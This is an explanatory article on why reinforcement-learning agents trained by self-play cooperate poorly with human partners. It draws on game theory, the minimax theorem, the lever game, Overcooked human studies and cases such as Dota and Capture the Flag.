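# Why agents trained by self-play fail to cooperate with real humans

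## What is self-play, and what counts as cooperating with a stranger?

Self-play trains a computer program to play a game by having the program, or copies of it, control every player. The method needs no human opponents, and it has produced programs that play chess, Go and poker better than the best human players. Researchers have also tried it in games that the players win or lose together, where the resulting programs usually do very well with their own copies and often poorly with people. Explaining that gap requires some terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and reward, and from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcome depends on what others choose.

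### Learning a policy from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent is the program that makes one player's decisions. At each step, it receives an observation of the game, chooses an action and gets a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it has observed. Most policies assign a probability to each possible action. In a cooking game where the pot needs one more onion, for example, a policy might give 0.9 to fetching the onion and spread the remaining 0.1 over the other actions. In current systems, a neural network computes these probabilities, and learning means adjusting the numbers inside it, called parameters.

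The agent is trained to maximize its return, the total reward over a game. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines this target as the expected value of Σ γᵗ rₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 20 that arrives a hundred steps from now counts for about 7.3. An untrained agent acts more or less at random. Training then makes actions more probable when they precede better returns than usual, and less probable otherwise. This procedure doesn't take into account how a person would play unless the designer puts that into the reward or the data.

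### One round of self-play

With a second player, the agent's reward also depends on someone else's actions, so the designer has to choose a policy for that player. In self-play, that policy is the learner's own. One round of a two-player game works as follows.

1. The training program loads the agent's current policy into both seats.
2. The two copies play a batch of games. Each acts on its own observations, and the program records what each copy observed, did and earned.
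3. The learning algorithm works out the return that followed each action and compares it with what the agent had been earning in similar positions.
4. The algorithm changes the parameters so that actions with better-than-usual returns become more probable.
5. The changed policy goes into both seats, and the next round begins.

The same scheme works with more players. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) had one network play all seven sides of the board game Diplomacy. They trained it for about 20,000 updates, starting from a network that had already learned to imitate human games. Other versions keep old policies as well as the newest. The general scheme of Zhang and colleagues stores a collection of policies, trains a new one against players drawn from it, adds the result, and then recalculates how often to draw each member. Even so, every player the agent meets comes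 from the same training process.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, state the goal of self-play in a cooperative game as finding the pair of policies with the highest J(π₁, π₂), the expected return when policy π₁ controls one player and π₂ the other. Because self-play chooses both policies, one can have any habit, however arbitrary, as long as the other accommodates it.

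### Best response and equilibrium

A small game from the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) illustrates this. Two players each choose A or B without talking, and both receive the number in the table cell that matches their choices.

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | 10 | 0 |
| Player 1 chooses B | 0 | 10 |

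A best response is the policy that earns a player the most against given policies of the others. If player 2 always chooses A, player 1's best response is A, which earns 10, while B earns nothing. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player can gain by changing only its own. This game has three equilibria: both players choose A, both choose B, or both choose by tossing a fair coin. If both toss a coin, either action earns 5 on average, so neither player gains by changing its policy alone, although both would earn more by agreeing on a letter.

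"Always A" and "always B" are conventions, meaning ways to coordinate that work only if both partners follow the same one. The rules of the game don't favor either. A self-play run normally settles on one because of some accident early in training, and a second run may settle on the other. If it does, each agent earns 10 with a copy of itself but nothing with the other agent.

Driving on the left or the right has the same structure. For a small demonstration in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one language model to pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, as is the practice in America, and another to pull to the left, a convention they attribute to India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The researchers created the conflict deliberately, so the result shows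 how badly a mismatch can disrupt coordination but gives little evidence of how often one would arise on its own.

### Three kinds of game

The A-or-B game is a common-payoff game, meaning all players receive the same reward. The opposite extreme is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Rock-Paper-Scissors is the standard small example. In each cell of its payoff table, the first number is player 1's reward and the second is player 2's.

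| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Paper | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Scissors | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

The game's only equilibrium has both players choosing each action a third of the time, for an average payoff of zero, and the players have nothing to gain by cooperating.

Mixed-motive games lie between the extremes, with players whose interests partly agree and partly conflict. The best known is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects.

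| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | −1, −1 | −5, 0 |
| Player 1 defects | 0, −5 | −3, −3 |

Player 1 earns more by defecting, whatever player 2 does: 0 instead of −1 if player 2 cooperates, and −3 instead of −5 if player 2 defects. The same holds for player 2. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium when the game is played once, and it leaves both players with −3, although each would get −1 if both cooperated.

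Cooperation can also fail where it is an equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters earn 4 each if both hunt stag and 2 each if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that hunter earns 0 and the other earns 3. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. But against a partner who still chooses at random, as partners do early in training, stag averages 2 and hare 2.5. Albrecht and colleagues point out that simple learners can drift to hare for this reason and then stay there, because neither gains by switching alone.

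Most situations offer some room for cooperation. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) argues that this is true even of simple two-player games, and gives a rough count of what researchers have studied. In machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, around 10 to 15% of citations of multi-agent work were to work on situations of conflicting interest, compared with 2% in economics papers.

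### Who sits in the other seat

A score in a cooperative game is hard to interpret without knowing who the partner was. The easiest test pairs an agent with a copy of itself, which gives its self-play score. Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs. In the simplest form, the runs use the same code and differ only in the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random choices. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) defines the cross-play score of two agents as their average score over the two ways of seating them. Scores from several runs can be arranged in a square table with a cell for every pairing. The mean of the diagonal, where each agent plays its own copy, is the self-play score, and the mean of the other cells is the cross-play score. The difference measures how far the agents rely on arbitrary conventions.

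In an extreme case from Hu and colleagues, two players each pull one of ten identical levers and earn a point if they pick the same one. Every agent trained by self-play learns to score 1 with a copy of itself. When agents from two separate runs are paired, they match about one time in ten, for an average score of 0.1.

Agents from one laboratory's code might still cooperate better with each other than agents written by different people. Wolski and colleagues tested this by varying programming details in 22 versions of one training method and keeping the 11 that played competently. In cross-play, agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, which is not a meaningful difference. The test covered only one method and one game. Pairing agents trained by different methods is a harder test, and *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for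 Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) measures cross-play between different algorithms separately.

The remaining test pairs the agent with a person. This is slow and expensive, so researchers often start with a human proxy, which is a model of human play. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) made their proxy by behavioural cloning, which trains a model to predict and copy the actions recorded in human games. They then ran a study with real people too. A good cross-play score can't replace testing with a proxy or with people. Two runs of one algorithm may cooperate well because the algorithm pushes both towards a habit that a person may not share.

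### Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork

Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with a partner never met in training, without time to practise together. Hu and colleagues introduced it as the problem of which general learning rule designers should choose when several teams build agents separately and those agents then meet once. The teams may agree on the rule beforehand, but not on how to play any particular game.

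The best policy with a stranger is sometimes one that self-play would reject. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) studies a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch a light on or off without penalty, or remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which lowers the pair's reward by 5. Partners with an agreed code use the light and earn 10. With a stranger who is equally likely to read the light either way, guessing from the light averages zero, so Alice should remove the wall for a certain 5. Several leading language models used the light anyway, while two much smaller models removed the wall. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, used "on" for cat, while GPT-5.2, as Bob, took "on" to mean dog. In its written reasoning, each model described its own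 code as the usual or natural one.

Ad hoc teamwork is the older and wider problem. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that joins unfamiliar teammates with no prior coordination and no control over how they behave. The teammates share an objective with the agent, though they may also have other aims. The agent may learn about them during play. A common method starts from a list of possible types of teammate and revises the probability of each as the teammate acts. Suppose the A-or-B game repeats, and the agent thinks its partner is equally likely to be a type that picks A nine times in ten or a type that picks B nine times in ten. After seeing the partner pick A once, the agent raises the probability of the A-type from 0.5 to 0.9 and can play A from then on. A zero-shot agent that plays only once has no earlier round to learn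 from.

Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork overlap. Hu and colleagues say that a zero-shot agent, unlike an ad hoc one, cannot update its policy after training. They also assume that its partner is built for meeting strangers, whereas an ad hoc teammate can be anyone. A fixed policy can still react to a partner, since its actions can depend on everything observed so far in the game. Mirsky and colleagues class zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all players receive identical rewards. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) notes that zero-shot coordination originally required partners trained with the same algorithm, but that later work also allows other algorithms and human players. Experiments with people need this broader definition because human players are not trained with an agreed algorithm.

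### Overcooked, Hanabi and no-press Diplomacy

Most of the evidence comes from a few games. Overcooked is a video game about running a kitchen, and Carroll and colleagues built the simplified version that researchers use. Two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. At every step a player moves in one of four directions, stands still or interacts with whatever is in front of it. Games in the experiments last 400 steps. The five original kitchens make coordination difficult in different ways. One is so cramped that the cooks collide, and in another neither cook can complete a soup without the other.

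Hanabi is a card game for two to five players who share one score. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a test for AI. The 50 cards come in five colours, each with three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and a single 5. The team tries to build a stack from 1 to 5 in every colour. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees every hand but their own. On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint names a colour or a rank and points out all the matching cards in one partner's hand. Giving a hint uses one of eight information tokens, and discarding a card restores one. The team loses one of its three lives when a player misplays a card, and under the published rules it scores zero if it loses all three. The maximum score is 25. Hints are too scarce to identify every card, so good teams also infer meaning from a partner's choice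 of hint.

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven European powers compete for 34 supply centres on a map of 75 provinces, and a power that holds 18 centres wins. All players write their orders secretly and reveal them together. A unit can hold its ground, move, carry an army across water or support another unit, including a rival's. Equal forces block each other, so support decides most fights. In the no-press version players may not exchange messages, but Paquette and colleagues describe how players signal through orders, for instance by supporting a neighbour's move to propose an alliance. About 60% of the human games in their dataset ended in a draw. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) describes the game as zero-sum over all seven players, but says cooperation is almost essential to winning. Any two powers can gain together at the expense of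 the other five, which is why *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) says the game has the difficulties of a mixed-motive game.

### Wanting the same thing, and wanting different things

In Overcooked and Hanabi, players want the same outcome but must find actions that fit together. Hammond and colleagues call failure to do this miscoordination. Communication largely solves the problem, because one player can announce a plan for the others to follow and nobody has a reason to lie. Problems arise when players have no time or channel to talk, or when nobody notices that they need to agree on a convention. Hammond and colleagues think it is reasonable to expect fewer such failures as AI systems become more capable. The cat-and-dog results only weakly support this expectation, since Hayler and colleagues found that stronger models and longer reasoning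 did not reliably help.

Diplomacy and the Prisoner's Dilemma raise the question of how players can cooperate when each could gain at the other's expense. Promises do little to solve this, because a player who promises to cooperate still earns more by defecting. Accurate prediction doesn't solve it either, because a player who is certain that the other will cooperate also gains by defecting. Fairness and punishment matter mainly in situations like these, and economists study them in laboratory games such as the public goods game and the ultimatum game. When the players are people, the same question can arise even in games with a shared reward. A designer can give two programs exactly the same reward, but, as Hammond and colleagues observe, two people on one team rarely want exactly the same thing. A person playing Overcooked may well mind who does all the carrying, even though the score is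 shared.

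## Why does a method that wins at chess break down when players must cooperate?

A chess program trained by self-play never plays a person during training, yet it beats people afterward. An Overcooked agent trained the same way often plays badly with people. The chess program benefits from a property of two-player zero-sum games that the mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928.

### What the minimax theorem guarantees

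Suppose player 1 uses a policy x, player 2 uses a policy y, and player 1 earns u(x, y) on average. Player 2 then earns −u(x, y). Player 1 can look for the policy with the best worst case, and player 2 can look for the policy that holds player 1 to the least. The minimax theorem states that in a finite game both searches arrive at the same number, provided that the players may randomize:

max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y) = v

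The number v is the value of the game. Player 1 has a policy that earns at least v whatever player 2 does, and player 2 has a policy that holds player 1 to at most v whatever player 1 does. When both players use these policies, player 1 earns exactly v and neither player can gain by changing policy alone, so the policies form a Nash equilibrium. Every equilibrium of such a game is a pair of policies with these guarantees.

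Equilibrium policies are therefore interchangeable. Suppose one training run ends in the equilibrium (x₁, y₁) and another in (x₂, y₂). If x₁ plays y₂, x₁ still earns at least v and y₂ still limits its opponent to at most v, so the result is again v. The agent doesn't need to know which equilibrium its opponent has learned.

An opponent's mistake can't hurt the agent on average either, because the agent earns at least v against every policy, including foolish ones. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the policy that plays each action a third of the time averages zero against someone who always plays Rock. If the opponent also had a fourth action that lost to Rock and Paper and tied with Scissors, the same policy would earn 2/3 on average whenever the opponent played that action.

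*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) measures this kind of safety as vulnerability, defined as the agent's score in training minus its worst score against a given set of new opponents. An exact equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game has zero vulnerability, and sound self-play algorithms converge to such policies. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) notes that, with enough computing power and memory, these algorithms would in principle solve any finite game of this type.

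Real agents only approximate an equilibrium, sometimes poorly. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained an agent called DORA on a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. It averaged 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. The researchers then trained an opponent solely to beat DORA, and it won 90.5% of its games. The theorem explains why self-play moves towards a safe policy, but DORA's record against people also depended on their not finding its weaknesses.

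The guarantee requires two players as well as zero-sum payoffs. *Securing Equal Share* (2024) gives a three-player game in which everyone votes 0 or 1. If all three votes match, everyone gets 0. Otherwise, the two players in the majority get 1/2 each and the third loses 1. Everyone voting 0 is an equilibrium, and so is everyone voting 1, but an agent that has learned to vote 0 loses 1 if it joins two players who have learned to vote 1. Agents trained by self-play have still beaten professionals at six-player poker. MacQueen and Wright suggest this is because the part of poker that self-play explores behaves much like a set of two-player games.

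### The same argument with a shared reward

Both properties fail in the A-or-B game. Its equilibria are not interchangeable, because "always A" earns nothing when paired with "always B". The vulnerability of "always A" is 10, which is the whole reward.

In any equilibrium, the other player's policy is a best response to the agent's. In a zero-sum game, that response makes the agent's payoff as low as possible, so the agent's policy will score at least as well against any other opponent. In a common-payoff game, the best response makes the shared payoff as high as possible, so the agent's policy can't score better with a new partner and may score worse.

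Planning for the worst possible partner rarely solves the problem. It helps in the A-or-B game, where tossing a coin guarantees an average of 5. But in the Overcooked kitchen where neither cook can complete a soup alone, a partner who stands still reduces the score to zero whatever the agent does, so every policy has the same worst case.

Outside two-player zero-sum games, self-play may not even reach a Nash equilibrium. Many self-play algorithms guarantee only that no player would have done better on average by sticking to one fixed action throughout training. Game theorists call this pattern of joint play a coarse correlated equilibrium, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) corrects the common claim that self-play always reaches something stronger. The pattern may depend on a history that the players share. Suppose two learners chose A together in half of their games and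 B together in the other half. Without that shared history, each one's policy is a coin toss, so their choices match only half the time and they earn an average of 5 instead of 10. MacQueen and Wright compare the shared history to a traffic light, which a newcomer to the game cannot see.

### Two game trees

Carroll and colleagues use two small games to illustrate the effect of a partner's mistake. In each game, the agent moves left or right, and then a person moves left or right. The agent's payoffs are the same in both games.

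| | Person moves left | Person moves right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent moves left | 1 | 8 |
| Agent moves right | 3 | 7 |

In the competitive game, the person wants the agent's payoff to be low. The agent expects a payoff of 1 if it moves left and 3 if it moves right, so it moves right. If the person then makes a mistake and also moves right, the agent gets 7 instead of 3.

In the cooperative game, both players receive the payoff. The agent now expects the person to pick the higher number, which makes left worth 8 and right worth 7, so it moves left. If the person makes a mistake and moves left too, both get 1, the worst outcome in the table, instead of 8.

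The agent wrongly assumed that the person never makes mistakes. If the person picks the wrong move with probability e, moving left is worth 8 − 7e in the cooperative game and moving right is worth 7 − 4e, so right is better once e exceeds one third. In the competitive game, moving right is worth 3 + 4e, which is never less than the 3 that the agent expected. Misjudging an opponent may make the agent miss a chance to win by more, but it can lose nearly everything by misjudging a partner.

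### The lever game

Cooperation can fail even when nobody makes a mistake. In Hu and colleagues' game of ten identical levers, two strangers match one time in ten. The researchers then change the game so that matching on one of the levers gives a reward of 0.9 instead of 1. Two strangers who each pull one of the nine better levers at random match one time in nine, for an average reward of about 0.11. If both pull the 0.9 lever, which they can single out because it is the only one with a different reward, they get 0.9 every time.

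Self-play agents never choose that lever, because two copies that have settled on the same full-value lever score 1. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, self-play agents again coordinated only with their own copies. The researchers' method, Other-Play, shuffles the interchangeable levers during training. Agents trained with it earned 0.9 both with their own copies and with agents from other runs.

The odd lever is a good choice even for an agent that is unsure what its partner will do. If the partner pulls it with probability q and otherwise picks among the other nine at random, the odd lever earns 0.9q on average and any other lever earns (1 − q)/9. The odd lever is better when q exceeds about 11%. The game leaves out labels and positions, which people rely on to coordinate. If the levers stood in a row, two people might both choose the first.

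### How a person differs from a copy

A person may follow a different convention from the agent's, play worse than the agent expects, or want something other than the game's reward. All of these problems lower the score or spoil the game for the person, but they need different remedies.

Language is the clearest case of a clash of conventions. Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) point out that an agent trained by self-play in a game with free communication would almost certainly not learn to speak English. Clashing conventions explain the low cross-play score in the lever game, since the agents are equally skilled and have the same reward. When an agent plays with people, a researcher could explain its convention before the game, and most of the loss should disappear if the convention is simple enough to follow.

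A less skilled partner lowers the score in two ways. Even a perfect teammate would achieve less with that partner, and the partner's mistakes may also lead to positions that the agent never met in training, where the agent plays badly. To separate these effects, Carroll and colleagues trained one agent directly with the human proxy used for testing. This agent's score is a rough upper limit for play with that partner. It was lower than the score of self-play agents with their own copies because the proxy plays less well. Self-play agents paired with the proxy scored well below this limit because of their own poor play.

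It is harder to say how much of the loss comes from unfamiliar positions. Carroll and colleagues found that agents did better after training with a model of human play, and they considered whether the model helped only because its erratic moves exposed the agent to more situations. They thought this unlikely because agents trained in a population, which should be more robust, had the same trouble. But a population that learns together may also share its habits. A planning program has no unfamiliar positions, since it works out a new plan from any position, yet it also did much worse with the human proxy in the two kitchens where they could run it. This is better evidence, but the planner assumed fast, perfect movement and people are slower, so the test doesn't separate the effect of convention from that of skill. The researchers accept that training on a wide enough range of situations might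 recover most of the loss. A more direct test would start an agent and its copy from positions taken from human games, where good play would show that the positions are not the problem.

The score may not reflect differences in what people want. In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe an agent and a person on either side of an obstacle that only the agent can move. The agent can push it towards the person and take a coin, or pull it away and let the person take the coin. The task succeeds either way, but the person may much prefer to take part. The researchers studied this in Honor of Kings, a video game between teams of five, where besides winning, players care about their personal rating, spectacular moments and collecting resources. They took an agent trained to win and trained it further with a reward for helping a teammate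 reach such goals. The reward counted only what the teammate gained beyond the level reached alongside the original agent. In tests with 30 experienced players, most were satisfied with the new agent and thought it gave them a better game.

If players preferred one of two teammates that won equally often, that would point to a difference in goals. The Honor of Kings result is less clear because the extra training also gave the agent practice with a model of human play, which could have improved its coordination.

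### Why more computing power is not enough

With more computing power, self-play gets closer to the highest score an agent can earn with its own copy. In the lever game, the agent already earns that score. Nine levers give the maximum score, and no amount of further training can reveal which of them a stranger will pull, because all nine score the same in training. Bakhtin and colleagues make the same point more generally in the 2022 paper, where they say that once a game involves cooperation, even infinite computing power and memory don't guarantee good play with people.

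Longer training may also do little about unfamiliar positions. As two copies of an agent improve, they stop making beginners' mistakes, so their games contain fewer of the positions those mistakes create. Designers can add random variation to the games, but that doesn't require more computing power. And if the reward leaves out what the person wants, maximizing that reward more exactly gives the agent no incentive to provide it. Extra computing power can help when designers use it to train the agent with other partners, human data or a different reward.

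### The cases of Dota and Capture the Flag

Two well-known systems seem to contradict this. The first, OpenAI Five, learned the five-a-side video game Dota 2 by self-play and beat the world champions in April 2019. People could also join its team, although OpenAI reported that the agents had trained only with copies of themselves. Its staff said they had expected teamwork with people to need special training and were very surprised at how well it went. Testers said they felt supported by the agents and had fun.

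These reports show that self-play agents can be acceptable teammates, which the theory allows but doesn't guarantee. But testers' impressions don't measure coordination, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that mixed teams may have done well because the agents were so strong individually. Dota is also close to the case that the minimax theorem covers. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the five copies on a team see almost the same information, so together they act much like one player against one opponent. That no longer holds when a person replaces one of the copies. In addition, a fifth of the training games were against older versions of the agent, and the heroes and their equipment changed at random. This variety should reduce the trouble with unfamiliar positions.

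The result was worse in Honor of Kings, a similar game. *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games* (Gao, Liu et al., 2023) reports that the best agents controlled their characters better than the top 1% of players but did not perform well alongside people. The agents' overall strategy was unlike a person's, and they had no way to discuss it. To address this, the researchers created a set of messages stating where to go, what to do there and for how long.

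In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 Capture the Flag agents together rather than by plain self-play, with changing teammates and a newly drawn map for each game. The agents they trained by plain self-play never reached the level of strong human players. In a tournament with 40 people, no all-human team beat a pair of the main agents, and teams of one human and one agent beat them about 5% of the time. Participants surveyed rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players, according to *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019).

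The 5% win rate shows that an agent and a person could win together against very strong opponents. But two agents would win half of their games against an equal pair, so replacing one of them with a person lowered the team's chance of winning from 50% to 5%. Some of that drop reflects individual ability, because the agents reacted to a new opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for people, and hit 80% of their targets, compared with 48%. Poor coordination may account for some of the rest. Jaderberg and colleagues rated players on the assumption that a team is as strong as the sum of its members, so a mixed team that wins less often than its members' ratings predict is coordinating badly.

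## What goes wrong when people play the kitchen game Overcooked with self-play agents?

Carroll and colleagues built their version of Overcooked to measure how much performance an agent loses when it trains only with copies of itself and then plays with people. They also wanted to know whether training with a rough model of human play would recover some of that loss. Later researchers have reused the kitchens, partly to dispute what the results mean.

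### The kitchens and the recordings

| Kitchen | What makes cooperation difficult | Human games kept |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks share a small space and easily collide | 16 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook has a shorter way to some counters than to others | 17 |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks travel round a loop and can block each other | 16 |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can finish a soup alone | 12 |
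| Counter Circuit | A good but unobvious method is to pass onions over a counter instead of carrying them round | 15 |

The researchers recruited pairs of players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and recorded games of about 1,200 steps. They dropped games that ended early or scored less than roughly what one person could earn alone (150 points in Coordination Ring). Any model built from the remaining games copies people who stayed to the end and cooperated at least passably.

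For each kitchen, the researchers split the games at random into two groups and used behavioural cloning to make a model from each. They used one model as a training partner and kept the other, the human proxy, only for tests. If they had used the same model for both, an agent could have scored well just by learning the quirks of the partner it was tested with. The models sometimes walked into each other repeatedly, so the researchers made a model take a random action after three steps in the same position. Most of the models, when paired with copies of themselves, scored about as well as an average person in the first three kitchens but much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

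The main comparison involved four agents. The first trained by self-play. The second came from a population of three agents that trained with one another, where a changed copy of the best agent regularly replaced the worst. The third, the human-aware agent, trained with the cloned training partner. In four of the kitchens it began with self-play and gradually switched to the human model, because agents paired with a competent model from the start tended to let it do all the work. The fourth was the cloned training partner, which was trained only to imitate people, not to score highly.

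### Scores with the human proxy

Each agent played 100 games with the proxy, and the researchers trained each learning agent five separate times. The self-play and population agents did very well with partners like themselves. With the proxy, they struggled even to match the imitation agent. The human-aware agent did better than all of these and came closer to the score of an agent trained with the proxy itself.

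The exception was one seating of Asymmetric Advantages, where an agent paired with the proxy scored more than two self-play agents did. Carroll and colleagues take this to mean that the learning algorithm had trouble with the role that the proxy filled, which is an ordinary training failure unrelated to playing with an unfamiliar partner.

A planning program that chose its actions using a model of its partner did well when that model was the exact proxy it would meet. When it planned with the cloned training partner instead and was then tested with the proxy, the pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing. The researchers had made both players deterministic to keep the computation manageable, so a single wrong prediction could repeat indefinitely. The loops are therefore weak evidence of how a less rigid program would do with a slightly wrong model.

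### The study with 60 people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, aged 20 to 59, to play with the self-play, population or human-aware agent. Each person played with only one of the agents (a between-subjects design). This prevents habits learned with one agent from affecting play with the next, but differences between people add noise to the comparison. Everyone played the kitchens in the same order, so practice may account for some of the differences between kitchens, though it should affect all three agents alike.

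The human-aware agent again earned the most. An analysis of variance, which tests whether group averages differ by more than chance would readily explain, showed an effect of agent type (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). In pairwise comparisons, the human-aware agent earned more than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population agent (p < .01).

These p-values probably overstate the strength of the result. With 224 degrees of freedom, the test must have treated every game as independent, although each person played up to five games and games by the same person tend to be alike. The researchers also removed 41 of at most 300 games. In some, the person did nothing or the game ended early, but in many the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to find out where it would fail. When these uncooperative games were included, the lead over the self-play agent fell just short of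 significance (p = .06), while the lead over the population agent remained significant. The overall effect dropped to F(2,250) = 4.10, which gives a p-value of about .018, although the paper reports it as below .01.

The uncooperative games are also the study's only evidence about people who want something other than the game's reward. Excluding them makes sense for measuring coordination, but it means the main result leaves out failures caused by players having different goals.

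The human-aware agent's advantage varied by kitchen. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, it did only about as well as the better of the two agents trained without human data. The cloned models played badly in these kitchens, so the likely reason is that the human-aware agent had trained for a partner unlike any real person. The similar scores don't show that self-play works well there. In Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and one seat of Asymmetric Advantages, people playing with the human-aware agent scored more than two people playing together. A conference reviewer of the draft by Carroll and colleagues pointed out that the error bars overlapped in all but two kitchens. The published test covers all the kitchens together, so it doesn't show which ones account for the result.

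### How the agents got in people's way

Carroll and colleagues describe several failures that they saw with both the proxy and real people, and they call their account of them speculative.

The Asymmetric Advantages kitchen has two pots, and the self-play agents had learned to use only the top one. Copies of an agent all follow this convention, but a person might not. For example, the agent could be waiting for the person to deliver a soup from the top pot while the person keeps fetching onions for the bottom one. The human-aware agent used either pot, depending on the situation.

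In Coordination Ring, the self-play agent usually moved in one direction for each part of the task, clockwise or anticlockwise, and acted as if its partner would too. People had no preferred direction. When a person came the other way, the agent kept walking into them until they gave way. This also looks like a clash of conventions. The human-aware agent kept to the shorter path when carrying a plate to collect a soup, but when carrying onions it tended to adapt to the person's route.

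The failure in Cramped Room looks different because the agent could have avoided it without knowing the person's convention. After picking up a soup, the agent always delivered it with the same three actions: right, down, interact. If a person stood in the top right corner, the agent still tried to move right, even though the person was in the way. With one extra action, it could have gone down, moved right, faced down and interacted, whoever its partner was. It needed to cope with a position that had probably been rare in training, since a copy of the agent would have learned to stay out of the corner.

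Carroll and colleagues also give a constructed example in which the person plays less well than the agent expects. The person stands near the dishes and a finished soup, while the agent faces a pot that still lacks an onion. The pair would do best if the person turned back for the onion and the agent served the soup, because each has the shorter way to that task. But the person is about to take a dish. The agent assumes that its partner will choose the best plan and goes to get a dish too, so both are fetching a dish for the same soup and neither is fetching the onion.

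The researchers also used each agent's policy to predict what people had done in the recorded human-agent games. The self-play and population policies predicted badly and were often confidently wrong, while the cloned models did reasonably well. This confirms that self-play prepares agents for the wrong partner. The test can't distinguish differences in convention from differences in skill, because the prediction is wrong both when a person takes another route and when a person dawdles.

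### Why the gap was smaller with people

The human-aware agent's lead was smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues guess that people learned the agents' habits during the game. In Cramped Room, for instance, people could work out the agent's delivery route and keep clear of it, which the proxy can't do because its policy is fixed. Such learning helps the self-play agent most, because its habits are the ones people need to work around. This fits the idea that clashing conventions caused much of the loss, but people may equally learn to avoid positions that the agent handles badly.

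Two other explanations deserve as much weight. First, the cloned training partner probably resembles the proxy more closely than it resembles any new person, since both were made from the same pool of recordings by the same method, so the simulation is an unusually easy test for the human-aware agent. Second, the researchers improved their training settings after the human study and reran only the simulations, so people and the proxy did not play with quite the same agents. The paper supports its own explanation with observations of play and doesn't measure how people's scores changed as they got used to an agent.

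### Unseen positions or clashing conventions?

Carroll and colleagues could not rule out the other explanation, that the human model helps only because its noisy moves lead the agent into more positions. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) describes the weakness of self-play agents as overfitting to training partners, which fits both explanations.

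*Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021), which shares three authors with the original study, tested the rival explanation more directly. The researchers trained agents with models of human play in four new kitchens. Some of the agents began each training game from a position taken from a game between two people. All the agents then faced short tests with an obvious right move, such as picking up a finished soup that someone has left on a counter. Starting from human positions raised the scores on these tests. But when the agents played with 20 models of people they had never met, it left the average reward unchanged for agents trained with cloned partners and lowered it for agents trained with hand-written ones.

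If a human model only widened the range of positions, widening it further should have increased the reward. But all these agents had already trained with human models and may have got most of the benefit that way, so the result is weaker evidence about pure self-play. The test scores support the rival explanation. No trained agent scored above 65% on the tests, whereas a hand-written planner scored 86% on those of unusual positions. Knott and colleagues also found that stray dishes on the counters alone could make a trained agent fail.

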